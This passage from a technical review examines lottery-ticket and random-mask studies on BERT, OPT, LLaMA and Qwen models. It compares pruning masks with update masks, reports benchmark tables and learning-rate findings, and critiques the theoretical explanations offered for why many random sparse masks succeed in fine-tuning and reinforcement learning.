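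A subnetwork counted as a winning ticket if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's. Every task had a winning ticket by this standard, at sparsities between 40% and 90%. The table shows three tasks, each at the highest sparsity where the search succeeded. In MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In CoLA, it classifies whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and in SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

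| Subnetwork | MNLI, 70% sparsity (accuracy) | CoLA, 50% (correlation × 100) | SQuAD, 40% (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 82.4 | 54.5 | 88.1 |
| Learned mask, pretrained weights | 82.6 | 53.8 | 87.7 |
| Random mask, pretrained weights | 67.5 | 9.6 | 31.8 |
| Learned mask, new random weights | 61.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| Learned mask, shuffled pretrained weights | 70.1 | 4.0 | 24.2 |

F1 measures the overlap between the network's answer and the correct one. CoLA uses a correlation that is zero for guessing, so a random mask that removes half of BERT's weights destroys most of its ability on that task.

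On CoLA, SQuAD and SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), random masks came close to learned ones only at 10% to 20% sparsity, if at all. Even 40% sparsity is therefore nontrivial for BERT. Movva and Zhao's translation Transformer tolerated random pruning better, but it could recover over several rounds of training, while BERT has only a short fine-tuning run.

The control with new random weights is harder to interpret than it was for ResNets, because discarding the pretrained values forces the network to learn English from a single task's examples. That would be difficult with any mask. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer usually worked better than drawing new ones, but still far worse than the ticket.

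Tickets matched the full model at 90% sparsity on two tasks, QQP and WNLI, but the QQP result is more convincing. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the ticket scored 90.0%, the full model 90.2% and a random mask 76.3%. On WNLI, a small and deliberately difficult task, the full model scored only 54.9%, and all the random controls scored above 53%.

If starting from pretrained weights already provides the benefit of rewinding, rewinding to a later point in fine-tuning should add little. Chen and colleagues tried rewinding to points between 5% and 50% of the way through fine-tuning. On MNLI, the score rose from 82.5% to at most 83.1%. On RTE, a similar task with only about 2,500 training examples, it fell from 66.1% to about 62%, perhaps because of overfitting. Small differences here mean little, since the unrewound CoLA ticket scores 52.1 in the table of rewinding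 results but 53.8 in the main results.

The useful weights also depend on the task. Most masks found on one task did worse on another than that task's own mask. The mask from masked language modelling was an exception, and at 70% sparsity it matched the task-specific masks on every task. Chen and colleagues call this subnetwork "universal", but several of the task-specific subnetworks fell short of the full BERT at that sparsity, so matching them is easier than matching the full BERT. When they pruned only to the sparsity of each task's own winning ticket, the mask from masked language modelling gave a winning ticket on five of the ten tasks. It came within half a point on three more and fell short by 1.6 and 2.6 points on the other two.

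### Removing weights or whole attention heads

Two months earlier, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) had reported a seemingly opposite result in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They pruned BERT-Base either by removing the smallest individual weights, 10% at a time, or by removing whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, starting with those that seemed least important.

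To estimate a head's importance, they multiplied its output by a switch ξ, equal to 1 when the head is on, and measured how strongly the loss L reacts to the switch:

I = E|∂L/∂ξ|,

where E is the average over examples. They did the same for the feed-forward blocks. Pruning continued for as long as the model kept at least 90% of the full model's score, and what remained was the "good" subnetwork.

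Prasanna and colleagues compared it with two others of the same size. One was a random selection from the whole model. The "bad" one contained everything that pruning had removed, topped up with a random selection from the rest. They reset all three to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned them. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs:

| What the pruning removed | Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
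|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full BERT | 84 | 92 | 56 | 89 |
| Single weights | Good | 84 | 91 | 54 | 88 |
| | Random | 76 | 81 | 16 | 24 |
| | Bad | 62 | 61 | 2 | 8 |
| Heads and blocks | Good | 80 | 89 | 50 | 75 |
| | Random | 79 | 84 | 42 | 79 |
| | Bad | 80 | 77 | 41 | 61 |

QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, and STS-B tests how well it rates the similarity of two sentences. For single weights, the results agree with those of Chen and colleagues. The good subnetworks nearly match the full model, while random ones lose 8 points on MNLI and 65 on STS-B. The researchers chose and scored the subnetworks on the same validation data, which favours the good ones but is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

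Random subnetworks made of whole heads and blocks do nearly as well as good ones. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the good subnetwork on STS-B and for the random one on CoLA, so it is uncertain which does better on those tasks.

BERT's shortcut connections may explain why the two kinds of pruning differ. When pruning removes a feed-forward block, the shortcut still passes the block's input unchanged to the next layer, and the other blocks stay intact. But randomly removing half of the individual weights distorts nearly every sum the network computes.

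The choice of heads also seems to have been partly arbitrary. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, and different runs on the same task kept different heads. Agreement between runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhuang Liu's group had found in 2018 that the choice of units matters little in structured pruning, though they trained the pruned networks from new random weights.

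"All tickets are winning" is still too strong a summary. The good subnetworks made of whole heads and blocks mostly performed slightly worse than the full model, so a random subnetwork can match them without being a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. The subnetworks also usually kept more than half of the model, so they had to overlap. If pruning keeps 60%, a third of the bad subnetwork's parts must come from the good one, and a random subnetwork shares about 60% of its parts with the good one.

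Prasanna and colleagues also tested much smaller subnetworks, made up of only the heads and blocks that survived in all five runs. For most tasks these contained 10% to 26% of the model's weights. The choice of subnetwork still made little difference on MNLI, where the good one scored 76, a random one 75 and a bad one 77. In the same order, the scores were 49, 15 and 13 on CoLA, and 80, 12 and 13 on STS-B. Choosing whole heads and blocks at random therefore also fails on some tasks once the subnetwork is small enough.

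They also gave BERT random initial weights, removed heads and blocks at random, and trained it on each task. It scored 63 on MNLI and 0 on CoLA, about the same as Chen's control, which combined a learned mask with new weights (61.0 and 0.0). The comparison is rough because the sparsities and types of pruning differ, but it suggests that a learned mask helps BERT little without the pretrained weights.

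### Masks that select what to train

The later studies use masks for a different purpose. A pruning mask sets weights to zero. An update mask decides which weights may change during fine-tuning, while every other weight keeps its pretrained value and stays in use. With pretrained weights θ₀ and a mask m of zeros and ones, the two kinds of network are

pruning mask: m ⊙ (θ₀ + Δ)

update mask: θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ

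where Δ is the change that training makes, starting from zero.

| | Pruning mask | Update mask |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the network uses | only the selected ones | all of them |
| Weights that training changes | the selected ones | the selected ones |
| Network before fine-tuning | the pretrained model with parts missing | the complete pretrained model |
| Network after fine-tuning | sparse | as dense as before |

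An update mask therefore doesn't produce a smaller network. Its main benefit is that fine-tuning uses less memory, because the optimizer stores its running averages only for the selected weights.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested how few weights are enough. They selected weights at random from the query and value matrices of OPT, a family of decoder language models, and fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from each of 11 datasets. They compared the results with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen matrix. These are the average scores:

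| Weights trained, as a share of the model | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA (0.05% to 0.24%) | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Training a random 0.1% of the weights worked as well as full fine-tuning in all three models. At 0.001%, the smallest model lost five points and the largest less than one. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks, but the same percentage of a larger model is also more weights. About 130,000 trainable weights are 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest. With that many, all three came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. With about 13,000, the two smaller models lost 1.8 and 3.5 points. The number of trainable weights may matter more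 than their share.

Random update masks work only if the learning rate rises as the mask gets sparser. For Llama2-7B on SST-2, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 when training 1% of the weights, 0.01 for 0.01% and 0.05 for 0.001%. In the OPT experiments, the learning rate for random masks reached 0.1, at which the other methods quickly diverged. Earlier researchers had usually treated random masks as a weak baseline, and some may have used learning rates that were too low.

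Xu and Zhang explain the higher learning rates with a simplified model, linear regression with many more weights than examples. If only a random share p of the weights is trained, the curvature of the loss is roughly p times what it is when all of them are trained. Gradient descent is stable only below a learning rate inversely proportional to the largest curvature, so training 1% of the weights allows a rate about 100 times higher. The best rates for Llama2-7B on SST-2 closely fit this pattern for trained shares as small as 0.01%.

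The higher rate is also necessary, because when fewer weights are trained, they have to move further. Suppose an output must rise by 1, and any change in a weight changes the output by the same amount. A hundred weights can each move by 0.01, which is a distance of 0.1 in weight space. A single weight has to move by 1, ten times as far. In the language models, too, the distance between the starting point and the solution grew as the masks became sparser.

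Random masks look better against full fine-tuning when the training set is small. On MultiRC, a reading task, OPT-1.3B trained on 1,000 examples scored 68.8 with only a random 0.01% of its weights tuned and 67.6 with full fine-tuning. With all 27,300 examples, full fine-tuning reached 81.2, while random masks reached 80.1 with 0.1% of the weights and 74.5 with 0.01%. Xu and Zhang say that sparse updates lack the capacity for harder tasks such as pretraining.

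### Rows and columns

Hardware processes solid blocks of numbers more efficiently than scattered weights. *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains slices, each made up of a few adjacent rows or columns of a weight matrix. It trains one slice in each chosen matrix, moves to another position every 500 steps, and keeps the changes already made. The set of modified weights grows during training, although only a small share of the weights is trainable at any moment.

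On mathematical word problems, LLaMA-3B averaged 82.1% with slices of five rows or columns and 80.3% with LoRA, which trained more than twice as many weights at a time. On seven image tasks with about 1,000 training examples each, a vision Transformer averaged 88.9% with five-row slices and 84.9% with full fine-tuning. As in the OPT experiments, training few weights may work better when data are scarce.

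Accuracy stayed within one percentage point wherever Kowsher and colleagues placed the slice. They also scored each weight's importance by its size and the strength of the signals it receives. Training the most important, least important, or random slices gave nearly identical results. Slices from the "losing" parts of a lottery ticket search did about as well as slices from the "winning" parts.

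Xu and Zhang had found the opposite for columns, which did worse than scattered random weights and got worse faster as fewer were trained. Differences in setup could explain this. Xu and Zhang trained only query and value matrices, while Kowsher and colleagues usually trained slices throughout the network. When Kowsher and colleagues restricted single-row or single-column slices to the value matrices, accuracy on SST-2 was 88.3%, compared with 92.6% when they also trained slices in the other attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. Moving the slices also added about 1.1 points on average across eight language tasks.

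Kowsher's group calls its explanation the Universal Winning-Slice Hypothesis, and uses "winning" in two senses. A slice is a "local winner" if training it alone lowers the loss at all, which is a far weaker requirement than matching the full model. A set of slices across several layers is a "global winner" if training it comes close to the performance of full fine-tuning. The theory rests on two observations about pretrained networks. Different slices of a matrix have similar statistical properties, and most of the task-relevant information lies in a few directions of the network's internal signals. The theorem assumes that every slice can affect those directions, which is much of what it is meant to explain, so the experiments support the claim better than the proof does.

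### Twenty random masks in reinforcement learning

The strongest claim for random subnetworks comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for teaching language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. For an answer with reward R, the strength of the adjustment is (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem.

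Researchers had already noticed that this kind of training substantially changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, even when all of them are trainable. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (February 2026), Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov tested using a random mask to freeze nearly all the weights from the start. They trained three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematical problems, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on sorting names alphabetically. Unlike Xu and Zhang, they selected weights from every matrix in the model.

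They tried 20 random masks per model and task, each leaving 1% of the weights trainable. In one passage they report that nearly all of these masks matched or beat full training, and in another that all 20 succeeded. The masks shared almost no weights. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either, was about 0.005.

That overlap is what chance predicts. Two random masks with density p have an expected similarity of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 0.01. More importantly, masks with so little in common all worked, which rules out the idea that reinforcement learning depends on one special set of weights in these models. Adewuyi and colleagues contrast this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, but Frankle and Carbin claimed only that a winning ticket exists, not that it is unique.

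Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights, fell sharply at 0.01%, and collapsed at lower densities. At 0.01%, the smaller models train about 49,000 weights and the larger one about 150,000. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the threshold is the same across tasks and model sizes. But their models differ in size only by a factor of three, so the experiments can't show whether the limit is a fixed share or a fixed number of weights.

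The learning rate again needed retuning. Full training used a rate of 0.000001, masks with 1% of the weights used 0.0001, and masks with 0.1% used 0.001. Xu and Zhang's regression model predicts these increases, although it describes plain gradient descent and the reinforcement learning runs used AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps. Training failed at 0.001% of the weights, where the rates were 0.005 and 0.01, well below the prediction.

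In some runs, the model's performance collapsed during training. This is a known problem in reinforcement learning, but Adewuyi and colleagues saw it much more often with random masks, especially very sparse ones. A typical random mask may therefore contain enough weights for the task and still be harder to train than the full model.

The choice of weights still mattered somewhat. In every combination of model and task, training only the first or last layer did worse than training weights scattered randomly across all layers at the same budget.

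The runs were also short, at 100 steps for mathematics and 150 for sorting. Where a sparse mask beat full training, the full model may have needed more training, as in Ma's experiments with undertrained ResNets. Adewuyi and colleagues call for tests on models of 70 billion parameters or more and on longer, more varied tasks, which might require more trainable weights. Xu and Zhang's results and the random masks in *SliceFine* support the basic finding, but both come from supervised fine-tuning.

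### A few directions spread over many weights

Adewuyi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the success of so many masks. Reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly at each step, partly because the training objective stops rewarding changes in an answer's probability beyond about 20%. For a small change Δ in the weights, the change in the model's output distribution is approximately

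½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. The explanation makes three assumptions:

- Only r directions in the space of weights have much effect on the outputs, and r is far smaller than the number of weights, d.
- Each of these directions is spread over many weights, so that no entry of its unit vector exceeds μ/√d for some constant μ.
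- Each step is small enough for the formula to hold.

Under these assumptions, training needs to control only r quantities, and every weight has a little influence on them. A large enough random sample of weights can then produce nearly the same useful changes as the full set, and so can another such sample, even if it shares no weights with the first.

The evidence for the first assumption is limited. Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient at each of 150 steps while Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to sort names, and found that about 44 directions accounted for most of the variation. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, so the number was guaranteed to be low. They did not test the second assumption directly, but they call it plausible for large networks.

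The explanation also fails to predict where performance falls. The smaller models began to fail at 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the 44 directions that should be enough under this explanation. The theory may still be right about why many masks work. The threshold may depend on constants that the theory doesn't specify, or on the difficulty of training at very high learning rates.

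### Pruning the frozen weights

Random selection can fail in BERT and succeed in Qwen because the two kinds of mask do different things. A random pruning mask at 70% sparsity removes 70% of BERT's pretrained weights, and fine-tuning has to recover what they contributed. A random update mask at 99% sparsity keeps all of Qwen's pretrained weights and lets training change only 1% of them, so training only has to adjust a model that already works.

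Kowsher and colleagues tested the role of the frozen weights directly. Before fine-tuning on four language tasks, they set a share of the weights outside the trainable slice to zero, starting with the smallest. The mask is an ordinary update mask when none of these weights are zeroed, but in effect becomes a pruning mask when all of them are, because only the slice and small parameters such as biases remain.

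Accuracy declined only a little when up to 20% or 30% of the frozen weights were removed, fell steeply at 60% or more, and was lowest when all were removed. The smallest weights were removed first, so random removal would probably have done harm sooner, as it did in BERT.

They also replaced the pretrained values inside the slice with zeros or new random numbers, and after brief training the network did about as well as before. When they instead gave the frozen weights new random values and trained only the slice, accuracy fell severely. The slice therefore succeeds because of the pretrained network around it, and its position and starting values matter little.
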